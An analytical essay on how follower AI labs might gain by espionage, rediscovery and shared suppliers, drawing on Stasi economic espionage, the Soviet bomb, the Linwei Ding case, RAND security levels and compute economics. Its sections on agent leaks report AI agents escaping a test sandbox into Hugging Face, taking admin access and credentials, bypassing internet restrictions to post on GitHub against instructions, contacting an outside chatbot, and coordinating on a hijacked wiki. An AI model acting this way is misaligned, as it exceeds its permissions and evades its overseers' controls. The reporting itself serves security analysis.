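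The published study estimates that without the espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The study's 2017 version put the productivity loss at only about 6%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. Even a 13.3% loss is modest next to the gap between the two countries. East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, and the loss would have taken it to about 30%.

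Two decades of continuous theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West in computers and electronics, but did not stop it. The Stasi tried hardest in this fast-moving sector, which accounted for about two thirds of the matched items. The sector was 4.8 times as productive in the West as in the East in 1972, and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

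### Who benefited, and from which secrets

Espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap was 12 times the effect in the quarter with the largest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who nearly understood a technology could presumably put a stolen document to use. A laboratory just behind the leader would probably gain more from stolen research than one several years behind, much as Anthropic was reportedly able to respond to OpenAI's o1 within weeks.

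A few items seem to have provided most of the benefit. The Stasi gave its top rating to only 2.8% of the items it assessed, and the estimated effect of each of these was roughly 70 times the average. However, items rated as having low value also seemed to help more than average ones. The number of stolen files is still a poor measure of the damage, because one training method that works could be worth more than thousands of routine documents.

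The study also roughly tests the substitution claim. East Germany stole technology largely because Western countries restricted what they would sell it. If theft replaces lawful channels, stolen information should have been worth more in sectors where East Germany had more trouble importing goods. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of this. They suggest that stolen know-how was harder to use without imported equipment, which may have cancelled out its extra value as a substitute. The AI equivalent would be a follower that steals a training recipe but cannot buy the chips to use it.

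The amount of theft fits the claim better. It had been falling in the 1970s but began to rise in 1979 and reached a record 15,658 items of stolen information in 1988, while the West was tightening its embargo. However, the rise began two years before Ronald Reagan became president and stepped up the restrictions. East Germany's leaders had also decided to make the country a world leader in computers, so they would have wanted more Western technology anyway.

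### What theft did to the thief's own research

East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The same information had no effect on patenting in West Germany, so the drop was probably not part of a general decline in those industries. Theft seems to have replaced some of East Germany's research, and the Stasi claimed to have saved the country about 75 million marks in research spending.

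The 2017 version of the study allows a rough estimate of how much this offset the gains. If East Germany had stopped spying and done no extra research, the gap would have been about 0.083 wider on the logarithmic scale. With the extra research it would probably have done instead, the gap would have been 0.061 wider. East Germany's own work would therefore have made up about a quarter of the loss.

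Some historians have a lower opinion of the programme. Glitz and Meyersson cite Kristie Macrakis, who considers it a failure because espionage demands secrecy and science needs openness. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to argue that the Stasi wasted much of its time and resources. Both views are compatible with a positive average effect, since most of the material could have been useless and a few items very valuable.

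A follower that relies on stealing AI methods might weaken its own research in the same way. If its researchers spend a year adapting a competitor's code, they get less practice at finding methods themselves, and the company becomes more dependent on further theft. But the weights of an automated researcher differ from what the Stasi stole, because the thief could use them to do its own research.

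East Germany is a distant parallel in other ways. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists East Germany's planned economy, the embargo and changes in how spies work as reasons for caution. It adds that the way stolen information raises productivity may not have changed much, especially in countries with strong central governments.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

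The Soviet atomic programme shows that theft can save a follower with first-rate scientists a year or more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was essentially a copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies that theft saved two or three years. Other historians have put the saving nearer to one or two years.

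Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb. It had very little uranium at first, and it had to build a reactor and chemical plants before it could make plutonium. A follower that stole weights would be in a similar position if it lacked the chips to run them. Soviet scientists also repeated many of the American measurements and calculations, partly because the intelligence might have been wrong or planted. A company that stole training code would have the same worry and would need to test the code before risking an expensive run on it.

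Theft does not appear to have weakened Soviet bomb research. By 1949 the designers were working on a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own, which they tested in 1951. They had used the American design first because they knew it worked.

But the Soviet Union's 1949 bomb design could still destroy a city after the Americans built better bombs, whereas a stolen AI model loses much of its competitive value once the leader builds a better one. The Soviet Union also did much worse with other stolen technology. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), its acquisitions during the Cold War often led to technical dead ends.

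### How theft affects the victim

Theft can also narrow a gap by slowing the leader down. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American firms, mostly from court records and reports of cyber intrusions. China benefited in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending had each fallen by roughly 40%.

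Kao and Tadepalli found no such fall when the attempted theft failed. In one such case, police arrested a technical director at the paint company Valspar before he could deliver its secrets to a competitor. The difference makes it more likely that the successful thefts caused the losses and that the victims were not already in decline.

The thieves seem to have gained less than the victims lost. American exports in the affected sectors fell by 60% over a decade, but Chinese exports showed no net rise. Other problems in those sectors probably caused part of the 60% fall, since a few thefts seem unlikely to have reduced the exports of whole industries so much.

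An AI leader might suffer less than these firms did. The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an established technology can earn money for years before somebody copies it. But AI companies replace their models every few months. A thief that used the stolen model only for research would also take no customers from the leader, at least until it had built something to sell.

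The victims did not become more secretive. They patented with foreign inventors as often as before, and other firms cited their patents just as often. If AI companies reacted the same way, a theft would not by itself close off any more of the lawful ways rivals learn from them. However, the leading companies already publish much less than they used to, and a serious theft would give them another reason to limit what each employee can see.

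### Known thefts from AI companies

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The nearest case was the leak of Meta's LLaMA models in early 2023, when somebody put the weights online for anyone to download within about a week of Meta giving them to approved researchers. LLaMA was not among the most capable models of its time, and Meta had already chosen to share it with outsiders.

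There is more evidence of stolen research secrets than of stolen weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the theft in April 2023 but did not tell the public, who learned of it more than a year later. The lack of any confirmed theft of weights is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

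The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

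The files Ding took described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but did not include weights or the recipe for a model. They covered how to build compute, which a follower with a stolen model would lack. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, his start-up claimed experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The evidence at trial concerned pitches to investors and an application to a Chinese talent programme, and did not show that Ding had built a working copy. The case therefore reveals little about how much the secrets would have helped a capable company.

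In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. On 20 August the judge threw out part of the verdict, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling.

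Ding's punishment was light. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of 10 years, but on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. That is about a thousandth of the smallest package Meta reportedly offered leading researchers in 2025. An engineer weighing such a penalty against what a rival might pay for the secrets of an automated researcher would not find it much of a deterrent, though the conviction would also end most careers in the industry.

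Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers ran campaigns to collect the outputs of models on sale, which is different from stealing weights or research secrets. But if its allegations are accurate, several companies were willing to use fraudulent accounts to get those outputs. Some might also be willing to steal weights or secrets if the outputs were no longer available.

The best-known account of how frontier weights might be stolen is *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In February 2027 of the scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Agent-2 has roughly tripled the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. Earlier in the story, Chinese leaders hesitate over when to act. They expect OpenBrain to notice a theft and improve its security, so they may get only one chance, but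 if they wait for a better model, they may no longer be able to steal it.

That dilemma arises because a single theft loses value as the leader advances. In the scenario, spies take algorithmic secrets all the time but expect to steal the weights only once. The scenario is not evidence that such a theft will happen or that it would work as described.

### Why theft is a better substitute for states than for American companies

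An American company that stole a competitor's weights would risk its whole business. The competitor could sue, obtain internal documents through the courts and ask a judge to stop the sale of any product based on the theft. Employees could also reveal the theft, because they move between laboratories and many know each other. If a scandal cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 5%, its shareholders would lose $75 billion, and few secrets are worth that much to a company already close to the leader.

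A thief backed by a foreign government has far less to fear. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* explains that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thieves, or those who benefit, are beyond the reach of American courts. Ding was within their reach because he lived in California, but prosecutors still could not prove that he meant to help China's government.

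A state can also attempt thefts that few companies could carry out. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Dario Amodei as saying in 2023 that Anthropic could not stop a state from stealing its weights if the state made that its top priority. Defences may have improved since then, but Anthropic's models have also become much more valuable.

The United States has begun to raise the penalties for foreign thieves. In February 2026 it used a 2022 law to impose sanctions for trade-secret theft for the first time, targeting a Russian broker, his company and an affiliated firm in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network while he appeals against his conviction, as reported in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US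 AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions matter to a company that needs American banks, suppliers or customers, but they are unlikely to deter an intelligence service.

State-backed theft is inefficient in its own way, because the people who steal a secret usually aren't the ones who need it. East German companies sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted. In November 1986, the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The first important deliveries that Glitz and Meyersson describe came about 18 months later, in May and June 1988. An AI company that waited that long for its government to steal a competitor's weights might receive a model worse than the one it already had.

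If automation narrows the lawful channels, American followers would probably lose the most, because they have had the easiest access to the leader's former employees and products and have the strongest reasons not to steal. A Chinese company has fewer lawful channels to lose and might replace some of what it lost through theft, although a limited supply of chips would reduce what it gained. The order of the followers could therefore change even if the leader stayed the same distance ahead of the nearest one.

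Stolen knowledge might also reach companies that would never steal it. Chinese developers often publish their methods and weights. If one of them built a model using stolen research and released it, an American company could read the paper and download the model without knowing where the ideas came from.

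## Whether automation makes a laboratory easier or harder to steal from

How much a follower can gain by theft depends on how well the leader protects its secrets. A laboratory whose agents do most of the research can share those secrets with fewer people, but it has to trust thousands of agents with them.

### RAND's classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), based on the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. It describes a matching security level (SL) for each class.

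| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Examples | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
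| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

SL5, the highest security level, is defined the most tentatively. A laboratory at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, whereas one at SL3 can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers.

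A competitor acting alone would usually belong in OC3, as would a laboratory employee, who has much less money but already has access. A competitor with a government's help could reach OC4 or OC5. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a laboratory does not have to be a state's top priority to become a target.

RAND has since extended the scale from weights to methods. Its 2024 report listed 38 ways of stealing weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways of stealing methods. Five of the six additions concern what people can see, overhear or remember.

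A laboratory can keep weights on its servers and off employees' laptops, as RAND expects at SL2 and above, but it cannot confine a method this way because the method may exist in code, documents, messages and several people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop said some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call.

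Protecting methods from a determined state would change how researchers live. At the highest level of security, they could not work remotely, would face travel restrictions and might have to live on site. Nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects. RAND consulted only 20 specialists, at a workshop in May 2025. They mostly agreed about how much such measures would cost, but not about whether they were worth it. AI agents did far less research at the time, so the specialists' concern with human spies may already be a little out of date.

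### What companies have claimed

Companies do not publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic came fairly close to doing so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard. It designed the standard to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers from stealing weights, but not sophisticated insiders or targeted attacks by states. That is roughly SL3 without the hardest insider cases.

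Detailed criteria for the top level are only now appearing, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first version. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues were still recommending that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

Nobody appears to have published an independent assessment of a leading laboratory against RAND's levels. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review in 2026, but the published findings do not show how well OpenAI would resist a foreign spy. The reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and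 Redwood had not verified this.

### How automation helps the defender

RAND's specialists worried most about employees who give secrets away, either because a spy recruited them or because they talked too much at a conference. An AI agent has no debts for a spy to exploit and cannot take a job at a competitor. If ten people can supervise work that used to take a hundred, a spy has ninety fewer people to approach. Strict security rules also become more affordable. A company could hardly ask a thousand researchers to live on site, but it might be able to pay ten enough to agree.

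Agents also make it easier to compartmentalise secrets, so that each person or system sees only part of the whole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalisation the most important principle for protecting methods. It is hard to apply to human researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several projects and cannot forget what they have seen. A laboratory can start an agent with only the files for one experiment and delete its working memory afterwards. However, a person or agent still has to combine the results, and whoever does so sees a great deal.

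A laboratory can also record everything an agent does and have another model check the record. Watching human staff that closely would drive many of them away.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than methods. If a laboratory allows no more than 10 gigabytes a day to leave the computers that hold a one-terabyte model, a thief would need 100 days to copy the model out, which gives the laboratory a good chance of noticing. A page of text describing a method is about 3 kilobytes and could be copied out in a fraction of a second.

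Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which the company's computing clusters block all outgoing traffic unless somebody has approved an exception. This helps protect both weights and methods, but any approved connection can still carry a page of text describing a method.

An unreleased model may improve a laboratory's security. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its isolated test environments since it developed Claude Mythos Preview. As long as attackers have nothing as good, the laboratory can find and repair some flaws before anyone else discovers them. This gives a company that keeps its best model internal a temporary advantage in defence as well as in research.

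### How automation helps the attacker

Agents need access to code, computers and experimental results to do research. Anthropic acknowledges that its internal use of agents had grown to a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring were not built for. An intruder who gained control of such agents could use their access.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far that access can extend. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud and obtained credentials for several internal systems. OpenAI attributed this to the agents trying to complete the test, and there is no public report that they copied weights or research secrets.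 But a thief controlling those agents might have had the same access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened.

Agents can also weaken the internal barriers meant to protect secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may show an employee material from a project the employee has no permission to see. Narrowing the assistant's access makes it less useful. A laboratory that trains a model on its own research records also has to keep the model from revealing them to customers, which is another reason to use such a model only internally.

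The agents' logs record a laboratory's successful and failed experiments in one place. That store is easier to guard than knowledge spread across many employees' laptops and memories, but a thief who gets into it obtains far more. A laboratory can limit the damage by splitting the store by project, though its agents then can't learn from failures in other projects.

Better models also help attackers who have little money or skill. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen less-resourced adversaries in particular. RAND's OC3 attackers include teams of ten professionals working for several months. If that means three months at 160 hours a month, the same number of agent hours would cost about $106,000 at the rate Wen and colleagues paid:

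10 × 3 × 160 hours × $22 ≈ $106,000

That is about a tenth of the OC3 budget. The comparison is generous to attackers, because those agents ran AI experiments rather than intrusions, and companies try to stop the models they sell from helping with attacks. Still, RAND's levels describe which attackers a laboratory's defences can stop, so if attackers become more capable and the laboratory changes nothing, its security level falls.

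At SL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out AI coding assistants that run outside the laboratory's own systems. A leader can use its own model instead, but a follower that depends on the leader's model would have to choose between SL4 security and the best available help with its research.

### What agents have leaked so far

A training method developed by one of OpenAI's internal models became public, and competitors' models could use it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, the company was testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model devised a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

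OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its internet access. Earlier models had stopped at those restrictions, so this leak happened because the model was more capable and persistent.

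OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries credit it, the first using 3,030 training steps and the last 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude found the submission, built on it and credited OpenAI's model. A rival's agent could presumably exploit a leaked method just as easily, even if nobody at the rival company had noticed the leak.

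Whether this counts as a leaked research secret depends on how strictly the term is defined. OpenAI wanted to keep the result internal, and it got out. But the result was an entry in a public contest that used a small model, and OpenAI has not said that it uses the method to train its products, so the commercial loss was probably small.

The September incident seems to have revealed even less. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run, which was supposed to have no live internet access, found a gap in the network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives details from OpenAI's report. The agent's task was to identify who wrote a blog post, using clues from the post. After a test question about the capital of France, it sent the chatbot 18 more questions. Fourteen contained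 clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to reach the web.

This account gives no sign that a research secret escaped, but the same connection could have carried a short description of a training method. The incident also shows that detecting a leak is not enough to stop it. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI's staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, which would have left ample time to send a single page.

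In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to store notes and coordinate their work, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Researchers found posts there that included notes on getting around restrictions, but no report describes the posts as containing research secrets. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. So there may be other leaks that the public has not heard about.

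The agents in these incidents gave information away while trying to finish a task, unlike an employee who sells secrets, who knows what they are worth and chooses the buyer. The information went to a public website or an unrelated chatbot, so a rival would have found it only by luck. But a leak on a public site is available to every rival at once, while a researcher who changes employers takes her knowledge to only one.

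### What the companies changed, and what it cost

After the GitHub incident and similar ones, OpenAI suspended internal use of the long-running model. It then trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

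The Hugging Face breach led to stricter controls, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says slowed research. OpenAI also slowed some training of its latest models, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*.

In response to the September incident, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and decided never to resume training the model involved. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company then built offline training environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially exploit while hiding from the company's monitors.

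OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the industry's recent pace of 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a laboratory that made no progress for 11 days would miss about half a point of improvement.

Anthropic expected Mythos to attract well-resourced attackers, so it began its main security effort in April 2026, before its own incidents became public. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. For this and other security work, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers, moved some researchers away from training new models and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

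In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment, where somebody had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic then paused some tests and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and part of that training was still on hold at the end of August. These measures did not prevent the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so they probably slowed the company only modestly compared with what it gained from using agents. Aiming for SL4 or SL5 would slow a laboratory much more.

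### Which effect is larger

If automation cuts the number of people who know a laboratory's methods from 40 to 10, and each has the one-in-ten yearly chance of joining a rival assumed earlier, the average number who do so falls from four a year to one. The laboratory is then better protected as long as its agents cause fewer than three equally damaging leaks a year. If it runs a million agent sessions a year, that means fewer than one such leak in about 333,000 sessions.

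So far, laboratories have added agents without clearly reducing the number of people who know their methods, so they face risks from both. Methods have therefore probably become somewhat harder to protect. Weights may have become easier to protect, because limits on outgoing data and access work well for very large files, although the administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained in July casts doubt on this. Protecting methods could become easier if companies employ fewer researchers and their agents reliably follow instructions.

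The companies hold most of the evidence needed to answer this question. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, but it has not said how often its agents sent internal material outside the company. Outside investigators have seen only part of the record. For its report on the Hugging Face breach, METR (2026) had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days, and they concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July. No company has published a comparison of leaks by agents with leaks by employees, or said whether an outsider has ever tried to take its agents' logs.

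## Channels that would stay open

Even if a leading laboratory could keep its people, papers, models and secrets from its rivals, it couldn't stop them from working on the same problems. They would still buy from many of the same suppliers, download other developers' models, and read whatever the law required the leader to publish.

### Finding the same thing independently

Scientists often make the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. The sociologist Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science contains thousands of such cases. In his view, a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem.

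The leading AI companies start from the same published research, use similar chips and software, and test their models on many of the same benchmarks. For example, if chips sit idle while a few slow agents finish their tasks, engineers at every company will see the same waste and have much the same options for reducing it.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for repeated discoveries in citation records. They used a score for how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

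D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. The study took 12,564 papers with a high score and at least 100 citations, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in 1936 and 1937.

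A few advances had far more duplicates than the rest. Three other collections showed the same pattern, including 1,434 cases that one researcher spent a decade finding by hand. Duplicated work probably concentrates on popular problems. A rival is therefore more likely to rediscover a general improvement to reinforcement learning than a repair to the leader's own software, though it also needs the repair less.

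Two papers that displace the same earlier work aren't necessarily independent. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 papers that a different citation measure had picked out as possible simultaneous discoveries. Only 34 acknowledged an independent counterpart. Another 30 were by authors who had spread their own findings over several papers.

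These studies don't report how long the second team took, which is what matters to a company trying to keep a lead. The closest figure for AI is Cottier's estimate of about six months, but possibly more than a year, for the ideas behind GPT-3.

A secret also lasts less time when more companies are looking for it. Suppose each follower has a one-in-ten chance every month of finding the leader's method. A single follower would take ten months on average, but the first of five would take about two and a half. If that company then published the method or sold a model built with it, the other four could learn from it through the usual channels.

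Automation may make rediscovery more common, because agents at different companies may try similar things. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose a direction, the agents soon settled on a few approaches. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers. Laboratories whose agents run on similar models would probably try ideas in a similar order.

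A follower also doesn't have to find exactly what the leader found. If the leader has improved its model through hundreds of small changes, a different set of changes with the same total effect would do just as well.

### What a follower's agents can do with less compute

A follower's agents can suggest many methods, but the company has to test them, and it may have far fewer chips than the leader. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much limited compute would matter. The researchers were to imagine their company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate.

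The researchers guessed that AI would progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for compute. If the same relationship held at every scale, a company with ten times as many agents as a rival, but the same compute for experiments, would progress 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast:

10^(ln 2 / ln 900) ≈ 1.3 and 10^(ln 20 / ln 900) ≈ 2.8

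A follower could therefore lose surprisingly little by having fewer agents. But in the scenario, the company had extra compute to run its digital researchers, whereas a real follower short of chips can only run fewer agents and fewer experiments.

The researchers also suggested ways to get more out of limited compute. Agents could catch subtle mistakes before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early, and test many more ideas on small models, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. They could also improve the prompts and software around a model, which needs little compute. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher noted that training on human feedback improves GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2, so a follower testing it on the smaller model might wrongly reject it.

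These are five people's guesses from March 2024, before agents did much research, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper:

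ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of compute with more or better research labour. If it is near 0, extra labour is almost useless without more compute. The estimate of 2.58 suggests that labour can replace compute.

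The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu measured compute by how many near-full-size experiments it could support. Such experiments need more compute as companies' best models grow. The estimate was then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither result is reliable. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

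A follower with few chips would be at a disadvantage whether or not labour can replace compute. The leader can use its extra chips to run more agents if it can, or more experiments if it can't. OpenAI is already shifting chips towards agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

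Human researchers, unlike automated ones, don't run on chips, and some followers can hire them for less than the leaders pay. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

A follower may also get less from the same method. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that methods for a model's initial training have improved its efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the training compute:

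capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose that the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and both have methods of quality 100. The leader reaches 100 × 100 = 10,000. If methods worked equally well at every scale, the follower would reach 10 × 100 = 1,000. But if the same methods have an effective quality of only 10 at the follower's scale, it reaches 10 × 10 = 100. A tenfold shortage of compute then leaves the follower a hundredfold behind, even though it has rediscovered everything the leader knows.

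Compute may limit research less than this suggests. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, wrote in a note for METR that they did not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also estimates whether a leader's progress could keep speeding up without any more staff or compute. This would require:

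return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × effect of better methods on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first factor at about 1 and the last at 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index. With those values, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index increased effective research effort by about 15% (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity rose fourfold after Claude improved by 16 points. That is about 9% a point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09), which is below the 15% needed, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

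On this estimate, a leader can't keep accelerating through better software alone. It also has to keep adding chips or people, so a follower that can do the same still has a chance of keeping up. But Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough and expect the 9% to rise as models improve.

Some followers have become more efficient because they were short of compute. Epoch AI mentions methods that DeepSeek invented to save compute, and thinks companies with smaller training runs can afford to take more risks. But it adds that many of the most notable advances came from companies with a lot of compute, such as OpenAI and Google. If a follower publishes an efficient method, a leader can copy it too.

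### Suppliers that several companies share

Chip makers, cloud providers and data firms work for several AI companies at once, so they learn things about one customer that would interest another. If one laboratory asks a chip maker to speed up a particular calculation, the improvement may end up in a chip or software library available to everyone. The laboratory's competitors then benefit without learning who asked for it or why. A new library can reach them in months, but a new chip takes years to develop.

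A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using and when a large training run begins, even if its contract forbids looking at the customer's files. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google rents its chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX, which develops Grok, reportedly does too.

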